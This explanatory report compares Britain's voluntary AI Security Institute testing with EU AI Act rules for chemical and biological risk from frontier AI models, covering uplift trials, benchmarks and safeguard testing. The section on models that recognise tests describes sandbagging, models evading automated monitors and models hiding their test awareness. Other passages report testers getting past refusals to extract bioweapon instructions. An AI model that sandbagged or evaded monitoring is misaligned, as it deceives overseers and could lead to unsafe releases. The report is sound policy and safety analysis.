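# British Voluntary Testing and EU Binding Rules for AI-Enabled Biological and Chemical Risk

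## What are the two systems, and what risk are they looking for?

Britain and the European Union both want to know whether advanced AI models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models that companies agree to share. In the EU, a law called the AI Act requires companies to assess the danger themselves and lets the European Commission check their work and fine them. Both systems concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. British documents mostly name only chemical and biological weapons, while EU documents group them with radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN.

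### How a general model could help

Frontier models raise concern because they are general tools. A model that can help a vaccine researcher with knowledge, planning or troubleshooting could give the same help to someone trying to cause harm. Specialists call such skills "dual-use".

In the simplest case, a model provides knowledge by answering a technical question that would otherwise send the user to a specialist or to several years of study. Planning means turning a goal into step-by-step laboratory instructions. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), models now write detailed instructions in seconds, pitched at the reader's level, while a human expert needs several hours. Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment went wrong. Experiments often fail, and a beginner may not know why, even with good instructions. Models can suggest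 causes, and the newer ones can do so from a photograph of the equipment or the sample.

A model's help matters little if people can find the same help with a web search. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources such as the internet. In one comparison by the AI Security Institute, non-experts wrote instructions for a biological laboratory procedure. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with a group that had only the internet (the confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if, hypothetically, one in five people in the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that a little over half succeeded with a model. That is a big difference, but it is a difference in written plans, which are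 some way short of finished experiments.

Uplift also depends on the user. A model that explains undergraduate biology very well may help a novice a lot but gives a professional biologist almost no help. A claim that a model "provides uplift" is incomplete unless it specifies the user, the task, and the baseline for comparison.

### Why both governments single this risk out

Developing biological or chemical weapons is a less common misuse of AI than fraud, but its worst case is far more severe. The need for trained specialists has long helped protect against these weapons, but the AI Security Institute thinks some of the barriers that kept risky research in specialists' hands are now eroding.

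British ministers and security officials have raised this risk. When the UK government (2025) renamed the institute, it listed chemical and biological weapons first among the risks the institute would study. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons, in the words of CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, added that McCallum had described rogue actors' interest in AI for biological weapons. That interest is evidence of motive, but not of how much a model would actually help such people, which is the reason for testing.

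The EU is also looking for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists CBRN incidents first among the large-scale harms that the most advanced models might cause. The Commission's Code of Practice, which companies may follow to show that they obey the law, names four risks that a company must assess every time. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, these are CBRN threats, loss of human control over AI, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

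A detailed account of what a model can do in biology or chemistry might itself help an attacker. *Our Research Agenda* describes the AI Security Institute's plans on cyberattacks and crime at some length but gives no details of its work on dual-use science. Outsiders mostly have to judge from averages and totals.

### Capability, safeguards and risk

People who argue about AI and weapons often misunderstand each other because "dangerous" can refer to what a model can do, what a user can get out of it, or how likely anyone is to suffer harm.

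A model's capability is what it can do without safeguards. Safeguards are the measures that stop users from getting dangerous help. A company can train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters that block harmful answers before users see them, and monitor accounts to ban people who keep trying. A malicious novice may therefore get less help from a very capable model with strong safeguards than from a weaker model with poor ones.

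The evidence that more capable models are harder to misuse is weak. The AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a standard capability test with their resistance to attack in a public competition, which covered many kinds of harmful request. Capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The effort companies put into their defences seems to matter far more.

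Safeguards vary in how hard they are to defeat, so knowing only that testers broke them leaves out most of what one would want to know. The institute's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they had examined by late 2025. But for two leading systems that came out six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of the earlier one and more than seven hours for the later one. A novice would presumably need far longer.

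Risk depends on more than whether a model gives an answer. The answer may be wrong, or usable only by a trained person, a caution the AI Security Institute attaches to its own safeguard results. Even with a correct and usable answer, an attacker still needs materials, equipment, practical skill and the luck to escape notice. The institute accepts that its tests do not capture everything that determines real-world impact. The EU's Code asks companies to try to assess every step from answer to harm and to estimate both the probability and the severity of that harm, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the estimate may be purely qualitative. Nobody has a well-tested method for turning a model's score on a biology test into the probability of an attack.

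The distinction between capability and safeguards nearly disappears for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Anyone who has the parameters can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any filter, so a determined user can obtain roughly whatever the model is capable of producing. The company cannot fix a weakness afterwards because it does not control the downloaded copies. One possible answer is to remove certain harmful material from the training data so that the model never acquires the capability. The AI Security Institute reports early evidence that this can work, but is unsure how precise or effective it would be in practice.

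### A research institute and a law

Britain's AI Security Institute is a team of scientists inside government. It tests leading models before and after their release and passes its findings to the companies, national security officials and foreign counterparts (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It is not a regulator and has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. That lack of power is central to the case for changing how the institute works in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Britain has no general law on the safety of frontier AI and leaves the uses of AI to the existing regulators in each field. The institute does not appear to want a regulator's role. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)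 that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

The EU's binding rules are in the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), a broad statute that also covers matters unrelated to weapons, such as hiring software and the labelling of deepfakes. The relevant rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to CSET's summary, the companies behind these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies and can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, and order a company to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual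 turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The British system is broadly voluntary and the EU system broadly binding, though signing the EU's Code of Practice is also voluntary. A company that signs and follows the Code gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators will assume that it is meeting its legal duties. A company that declines has the same duties but must find another way to show that it meets them. According to CSET, OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support for the Code when it came out in July 2025, while Meta said that it would not sign. Meta is still subject to the law but gave up the easier way of proving compliance.

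The Code also leaves companies a good deal of discretion, because each signatory sets its own level of acceptable risk. It has to define that level in advance, so that it cannot quietly accept more risk when a release date approaches.

The two systems also differ in who does the testing. In Britain the state tests models that companies volunteer. Under the EU's Code the company does most of the testing, or pays for it, and sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining how it assessed and reduced the model's risks. The Commission may then run its own tests. The British state therefore has a weaker legal position but, at least at first, a more direct view of the model.

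### Timeline

| Date | Britain | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | The government hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and founds the AI Safety Institute | |
| August 2024 | | The AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The institute becomes the AI Security Institute | |
| July 2025 | | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| August 2025 | | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
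| August 2026 | | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| August 2027 | | Deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025 |

The change of name narrowed the institute's public purpose. At its launch, the stated goal was to explore every risk, from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists were there to work on the most serious emerging risks, not to decide what counts as bias. His first example was AI's potential to assist with chemical and biological weapons. Kyle also insisted that the institute's work would not change. That seems plausible for weapons research, since the new name only made it more prominent.

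From August 2025 to August 2026, companies had legal duties under the EU rules, but the Commission could not yet investigate, order corrections or fine anyone (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In December 2026 the EU's enforcement powers are four months old, compared with three years of British testing, so any verdict on how well those powers work has to be provisional.

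(The EU has also postponed some of the Act's rules, which causes confusion. The delay applies to "high-risk" uses of AI, some of which now have until December 2027, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. While EU institutions were still negotiating the change, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that it did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.)

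### What the comparison has to answer

In both Britain and the EU, officials may know a good deal about dangerous models that independent scientists do not. Britain's AI Security Institute acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that for its first two years it shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. Under the EU's Code, companies report to the AI Office before release, but CSET found that they have to publish even a summary only under limited conditions.

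The two systems also differ in what developers must change after someone finds a problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was concerned about what happens when a company and the public testers disagree about whether a model is safe. Britain's voluntary system does not guarantee that the company will act. The European Commission can order it to, but needs enough evidence and staff to use that power effectively.

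The EU's system requires companies to do more paperwork and may take them more time, and it needs a supervisor with enough expertise to assess what they submit. Britain's system requires less of companies but depends on their goodwill and the US government's. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before the institute regained access, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

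## What can tests reveal about a model's chemical and biological capabilities?

Britain's institute, the contractors who test models for the European Commission and the companies themselves use the same few kinds of test. Testers can put hundreds of exam questions to a new model quickly and cheaply. Finding out whether the model would help someone do laboratory work takes months, a laboratory and many participants. Much more of the published evidence therefore concerns what models can write than what people can do with it.

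### Question sets

A question set is an exam that testers write and give to both human experts and the model, using the experts' results as a baseline. The AI Security Institute has one set for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions about experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. It developed both sets privately, which should help keep the answers out of models' training data.

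The questions are hard enough that experts scored only 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. In 2022, models' biology scores were about 40 percent below the experts'. A model first beat the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored 60 percent higher than they did. These percentages are relative to the experts' score, so the best model got about 61 marks out of 100, against the experts' 38. Models did less well against experts in chemistry than in biology, but the gap was narrowing.

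The results also depend on who counted as an expert. Most comparisons of this kind mention PhDs, but the institute's baseline group could also include people it considered equivalent, such as professionals with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may have spent little time in a laboratory. A more demanding comparison also favoured the AI model. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

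A high exam score is good evidence that a model has the knowledge tested, but poor evidence of what a user would get out of the model. Specialists write the exam questions in technical vocabulary and include the relevant facts, whereas someone without training has to come up with the question and notice if the answer is wrong.

### Written plans

Planning tests ask for more than an exam does. The model has to produce a full set of laboratory instructions, and one missing component can make the whole plan useless. The AI Security Institute scores these plans from 1 to 10, where anything below 5 lacks at least one essential component. Language models do the scoring, so the institute tried out some of the plans in a real laboratory to check that the scores meant something. Models began to write feasible plans in late 2024. (Trained staff presumably did the laboratory work. If so, the check shows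 that the plans were sound, but not that a beginner could have followed them.)

The institute also gave models search and analysis tools and set them biological design tasks on a computer. Models could find the information they needed from high-level instructions alone but struggled to assemble it into a finished design. The institute still thinks AI help might cut this sort of work from weeks to days.

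The institute's best-known result is still that non-experts who wrote plans with a model's help had 4.7 times the odds of success. Its report does not give the number of participants in that comparison or the success rate in either group. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the result as "almost five times more likely", but odds are not the same as likelihood. The two are nearly the same when success is rare, but the gap grows as success becomes more common. Without the success rates, nobody outside the institute can tell how accurate that wording is.

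### Troubleshooting

Many specialists would say that troubleshooting is the hard part of laboratory work, and that people learn it mainly from colleagues. A model that is good at it might replace some of that training. On the AI Security Institute's troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44 percent in biology and 38 percent in chemistry. A model first outperformed them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested did. In biology, the best systems scored almost 90 percent higher than the experts, or roughly 83 percent against 44 percent.

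The institute then used photographs and non-specialist wording to make the questions more like those a beginner would ask. Experts scored 42, 48 and 64 percent on the three groups of these questions. Until recently, the models' answers were far worse than the advice of a PhD student in a relevant laboratory, but in mid-2025 models overtook the experts on these questions too.

These results are impressive but have two weaknesses. Language models mark the answers to the troubleshooting questions, and the institute is still working out how to check their marking. The questions also start after somebody has noticed a problem and can describe or photograph it. A beginner may carry on with a failed experiment for days because nothing looks wrong.

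All these scores come from models released before November 2025, and today's models are considerably stronger. The December 2025 figures appear to be the latest that UK AISI has published for general models. The only two posts it labelled "Chem-Bio" on its blog in 2026, both from October, are instead about biological AI models, which learn from data such as protein sequences.

### Novices in a laboratory

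The most realistic test gives untrained people a laboratory task and randomly assigns some of them to use a model. The AI Security Institute has run its own laboratory studies but has published only a brief summary of the results. It reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. Some novices also succeed without a model, so the first finding can't show uplift without a comparison group. The second might arise because success leads to more use, since people whose experiments are going well have more to ask about.

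Few trials have published numbers, and most of those are tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which employees with no laboratory experience attempted a short series of basic tasks using either a reasoning model or only the internet. The paper's premise is that untrained people lack skill more often than knowledge. If so, knowledge tests will tend to overstate the danger from novices.

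Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet only. Over eight weeks, the participants attended 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together resembled demanding virology work.

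The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions. Participants received a goal for each task and had to choose the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The group with models could use any of those on offer from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the results did not know who belonged to which group, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance. (One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.)

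The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people did (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet-only group (6.6 percent). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent with models and 12 percent without, so they overestimated both how often novices would succeed and how much models would help.

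The other results were more favorable to the models. In cell culture, a basic laboratory skill, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. The group with models also finished this task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues then broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people reached the step with models than without.

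After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a "typical" task was 1.42 times as high with AI help, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that the true effect is positive. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it uses much more of the data.

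Both groups, including the one with models, rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to find them less helpful, while those without models grew more convinced that they were missing something. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analyzing genetic sequences. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

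It is debatable how far this result applies to a real attack. The work was easier than it would be in reality, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project. But the participants were beginners with a few weeks to work, and the models are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

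### How both results can be true

The British finding of "almost five times" and the Boston trial's finding of "no significant difference" would barely be compatible if the two studies had measured the same thing. Converted to odds, the top of the range for the Boston trial's main outcome is roughly 2.9, and the bottom of the British range is 2.8.

The AI Security Institute counted feasible plans, while Hong and colleagues counted finished laboratory work. A model can supply most of what a plan needs, because a plan is text, but it can't do the laboratory work. A novice might go from a hopeless plan to a good one and still fail for the same practical reasons as everybody else. The two studies may also have used different models, since the institute does not name those its participants used.

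The numbers also take different forms, and the difference matters. Suppose a model multiplies a novice's odds of success by five. How many more people would succeed depends on how many would have succeeded without the model.

| Invented task | Success without a model | Success with a model | Extra successes per 100 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard | 1% | about 5% | 4 |
| Hard | 5% | about 21% | 16 |
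| Moderate | 50% | about 83% | 33 |

On the moderate task the success rate does not even double, although the odds are five times as high. On the very hard task it rises almost fivefold, yet 95 people in 100 still fail. (Four extra successes per 100 people is not necessarily reassuring if the task is making a weapon.)

In a trial of the hard task with 75 people in each group, about four people would finish without a model. If a model multiplied the odds of finishing by five, about 16 would finish with it, and the trial would probably detect the difference. If the model only doubled the success rate, about eight would finish, and a result of eight against four could easily be luck. A standard statistical test would require about 12 against four to count the difference as significant. A trial of this size would therefore usually miss a doubling, even though it might matter a great deal.

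The Boston trial was also too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Its planners had assumed success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, and 150 people would have been more than enough to detect that difference. Given the actual success rates, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices five times as likely to complete the work, but weak evidence against a twofold effect.

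The one remaining disagreement between the studies is over whether people who use a model more do better. In the institute's laboratory studies, they did. In the Boston trial, neither the amount of use nor the number of uploaded images predicted success at cell culture. Different tasks or newer models might explain the difference, but this is hard to investigate while the British studies remain unpublished.

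### How developers classify their models

Before anyone can run a large trial on a new model, companies have to decide what precautions it needs. They do this by combining several kinds of test. Anthropic, for example, had specialists try to get dangerous help from Claude Mythos Preview, ran two uplift trials and used a set of automated tests.

Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds. CB-1 covers capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers capabilities relevant to making new ones. According to MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of Anthropic's evidence, CB-2 depends on whether a model lets a well-resourced team replace the "extremely specialized expertise" that a novel weapon would require. Because CB-2 concerns help to professionals, a trial with undergraduates has little bearing on it.

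In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it treats as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 in these tests and kept several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. Those weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts. The company released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as its recent Fable models. A company can apply the precautions for a threshold without having proved that the model has crossed it, so treating a model as having CB-1 capabilities does not conflict with the weak result in Boston.

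Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security work can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

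The evidence for that judgment is mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's test results, quotes the main findings. Teams had 16 hours to produce a scientific proposal with the model's help, and graders then rated the proposals. They estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants in two exercises, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no proposal scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and at computation, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

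So the model saved experts a great deal of time on proposals that probably would not have worked. Mowshowitz agrees that this falls short of CB-2 but objects that Anthropic has not said what result would have reached that threshold. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance, since each new model looks like a small step from the last. His first objection seems stronger, because a threshold is much more useful to outsiders if they can tell beforehand what would count as reaching it.

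Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy. MCNAIR questions how heavily the judgment on Mythos 5.1 depended on exercises with human participants, which are slow to repeat for every release. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026.

A model below the CB-2 threshold can still be harmful. Anthropic also placed the earlier Claude Mythos 5 below it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

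### When a test draws out too little

A good score proves that a model can do the tested task, but a bad score is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have worded the prompts badly, allowed too little computing time or left out a tool the model needed. Specialists call it under-elicitation when a test draws out less than the model can do.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts that its results may be too low because it often cannot give a model extra training for the task, does not let models use as much computing power as they could, and does not always build custom software around them. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from cybersecurity, where two weeks of work on the instructions and tools around one model raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model. In mid-2026 AISI added that raising the limit on computing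 power changes both the capability that testers measure and how fast frontier models seem to improve. The size of the effect in biology is unknown. It is probably smaller for exam questions than for long design tasks, where a model can use extra time and tools.

Safeguards can also lower a score. If a model refuses half the questions, its score reflects its refusals more than its knowledge. Testers therefore like to have a version with some safeguards removed, which normally only the developer can provide.

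Participants in human trials can also fail to use a model's full abilities. In the Boston trial, 40 percent of people with access to models never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret them. Hong and colleagues suspect that using a model well takes more skill than a four-hour course can teach. Such underuse is realistic if the trial is meant to measure the risk from an ordinary novice in 2025, but misleading if it is meant to measure the risk from a patient attacker who has practised for a year.

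The same problem affects the judgment on Mythos 5.2. The teams in Anthropic's exercises reported significant trouble with the product and its tools, which the company does not necessarily attribute to the model. Some of the low feasibility scores might have been higher with better software or more than 16 hours. Those changes presumably wouldn't be enough to raise a 3 to a passing grade, but no one has shown this.

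### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with real users. It might even score badly on purpose, which specialists call sandbagging. Sandbagging would be the worse problem for chemical and biological risk, because a company could then release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

When researchers tell them to, some models can lower their scores on dangerous tasks while doing as well as before on harmless ones, and they can do it subtly enough to avoid detection by automated monitors. It is less clear whether models do this without being told to. The AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no case in which a model reasoned openly about underperforming, although in a few cases a model did notice the test and act differently. The search relied on what models wrote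 down, so it could have missed a model that didn't write out its reasoning.

That caveat has become more important. Anthropic measures how often its models mention that they might be in a test, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so less than its predecessor. But in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's admission that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. He expected later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less, though he did not think this was distorting the results much yet. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

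A model's awareness that it is being tested probably distorts a biology test less than a test of good behaviour. The model has no reason to do worse on a biology test unless it is trying to fail, and so far there is no sign that models try to fail. Testers would still like a check that does not depend on a model's own account of itself. The AI Security Institute has tried tools that look for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in a model's internal activity. They worked well on small models and less well on a larger one with a more complicated task. They also require access to the model's internals, whereas the institute runs its ordinary tests through a remote connection that the developer provides.

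## How does Britain's institute test models without legal powers?

The AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer chooses to give it access. The leading companies have mostly been willing. In September 2026, however, Anthropic launched a model without giving the institute access, apparently because the US government wanted to test it first.

### Why companies agree

The arrangement goes back to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development surprised even them. He announced the institute that November, and ministers presented testing as groundwork for regulation. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* called a better understanding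 of the risks "the first step", which would then inform the country's AI rules. Those rules have not followed, and in June 2026 a member of the House of Lords was still asking about "the promised AI Bill", according to the official record of the debate, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Companies benefit from sharing their models because specialists look for dangerous weaknesses before criminals do and report them to the company privately. Companies presumably also like to be on good terms with a government that might one day regulate them. A minister instead told the Lords that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access". This is probably partly true, since few other governments could offer a team of the same size.

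The terms on which companies give the institute access to their models are mostly secret. DSIT (2026), the science department that ran the institute at the time, reported in July that it had "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers", but the texts do not appear to be public. Outsiders don't know how much notice a company has to give, whether it can withdraw, or whether it can stop the institute from publishing something. The agreements did not prevent Anthropic from launching a model in September that the institute had never seen.

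### What the testers receive

At a minimum, testers can send questions to a model and read its answers, as a customer would. That is enough to check whether the safeguards work, but testers also need a version that rarely refuses if they are to find out what the model can do. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026 after a cybersecurity test went wrong, says that the institute deliberately tests models "with some safety filters disabled". The report is about cyberattacks, but the institute presumably wants the same for chemistry and biology.

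Such a version normally has to come from the developer, so a company could keep a promise of "access" by handing over the version it sells to the public. The institute would then still have to guess at the model's full capability. Outsiders can't check how often this happens. The institute has admitted that it often can't give a model extra training for a test, which suggests that companies rarely hand over that much control.

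It is less clear what companies tell the institute about how they built a model. The New York Times reported that researchers at the AI Security Institute receive no information about how the leading models are trained, but the institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". Both could be right if companies explain their safety work but not their training. Training information matters for chemical and biological risk because it makes a low score easier to interpret. The model may never have been trained on the relevant science, or it may have been trained on it and be withholding what it learned.

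The institute does not seem to have published how long companies give it to test a model, either. The best public clue is a Cabinet Office statement on 9 September 2026 that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "only last week" before its public release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. OpenAI released Astra on Thursday of that same week. Testing may have begun much earlier, but if it continued until a few days before the launch, OpenAI had little time to act on late findings.

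A laboratory trial with novices cannot fit into that window. The Boston trial needed eight weeks of laboratory sessions, plus time to analyse the results. Unless a company shares a model months ahead, chemical and biological testing before release is limited to quick methods, such as question sets, written plans and attempts to get past the safeguards. Slower studies have to use models that are already released, and companies have usually released a stronger model by the time those studies finish.

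### What the chem-bio team does

The most detailed public description of the team is a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. The team assesses what models can do in scientific research and in chemical and biological misuse. It separately assesses how well technical safeguards limit the danger. Its members include virologists, bacteriologists, machine learning researchers, software engineers, behavioural scientists and people with long experience in chemical and biological weapons policy.

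The institute needs that mix of staff because no one profession has all the necessary skills. A virologist can tell whether an answer about viruses is right but may not know how to run a test hundreds of times or why a model's score has changed. An engineer can do both but may not be able to tell a sound laboratory plan from one that is merely plausible. Behavioural scientists know how to design studies of people using a model.

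The advertised post on biological AI models gives some idea of how the team proceeds. The researcher turns a vague worry about what a model might enable into a question that an experiment can answer, then chooses a baseline for comparison and runs the test. Good performance on a computer may mean little in a laboratory, so they check the results against published experiments, expert opinion and sometimes the work of outside laboratories. Finally, they write up the findings for officials who have to make decisions. The team is advertising for people who can explain uncertainty to non-specialists "without blurring the bottom line", which is hard with evidence of this kind.

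The institute's work on safeguards is more adversarial. In May 2026, reporters from The New York Times watched four of its experts try to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot, which refused at first but eventually provided them. The newspaper agreed not to name the model. The safeguards failed against specialists, but virologists would have to judge whether the instructions would have worked.

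The team is about to grow, and the institute expects to "hugely scale" the range and complexity of its chemical and biological tests over the following twelve months. It also expects to work more closely with AI companies, the biotech and pharmaceutical industries and the security services.

### Who sees the results

Each company sees the institute's findings about its own model. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team for attacking safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and then report back. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament from March, Narayan (2026) described an exchange of information with developers and said that testing had found many vulnerabilities. A company can still release a model after the institute finds problems with it. In June a peer complained, and the minister did not dispute, that Anthropic had released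 Fable 5 even though the institute had found ways round its safeguards, including some that might yield instructions for dangerous substances.

A minister gave the Lords one example of how officials use the institute's findings. After the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the government worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on how to protect themselves. Advice about a biological danger would probably go to far fewer people, because publishing it might help an attacker.

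The public learns the least about the tests. Some secrecy is unavoidable with weapons, but it also covers matters unrelated to weapons science, such as which companies have cooperated.

### Staff and money

Reports of the institute's size differ partly because they count different people. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026. In June, the institute's website listed more than 100 technical staff and listed its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. DSIT also wrote of "over a 100 technical staff" in July. The newspaper's figure is therefore probably too low for the whole organisation, and a count of all staff could be much higher. None of these sources gives the size of the chem-bio team.

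The budget figures are also easy to misread. The New York Times reported £360 million of government backing, without a period. The institute's website gave £66 million per financial year. At that rate £360 million would last about five and a half years, so it must be a total for several years. The difference matters when people compare countries. The newspaper set the £360 million, or about $480 million, beside the roughly $10 million that the US testing body was due to receive in 2026, which makes the British institute look 48 times as rich. On a yearly basis the British figure is about $88 million, or nearly nine times as much. (The institute also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers, which the £66 million may not include.)

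Even so, the institute struggles to compete for staff. Most of its offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, and many of its researchers turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. The pace is also hard on them, and several have reportedly been signed off work with stress, according to City AM's *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (2026).

The AI Security Institute has also moved closer to the prime minister, and its government page now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office. In September Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, said that giving AI minister Kanishka Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table had raised the level of the government's discussion of AI. These changes give the institute no new power over companies, but they may have helped when the problem turned out to be diplomatic.

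### What a government tester adds

AI companies have capable biologists and can hire outside firms, but a government tester can also use secret information. The chem-bio post requires two levels of security clearance. The first normally requires five years' residence in Britain, and the second, called developed vetting, requires around ten.

A biologist without clearance can judge whether a model's answer is correct, but it is harder to judge how much the answer would help a real attacker. That depends on what attackers have tried and where they got stuck, and some of that information is presumably in classified files. Someone who has read them may recognise that an apparently ordinary piece of advice solves a problem that stopped an earlier plot, or that an alarming answer is useless. Intelligence officers, in turn, have a better idea of what to look for if they know what models can do.

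For its chem-bio post, the institute favours people who have worked with the Ministry of Defence, the UK Health Security Agency or the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does Britain's defensive research on chemical and biological weapons. The institute's staff already include people from the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, its director until this year, had been the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

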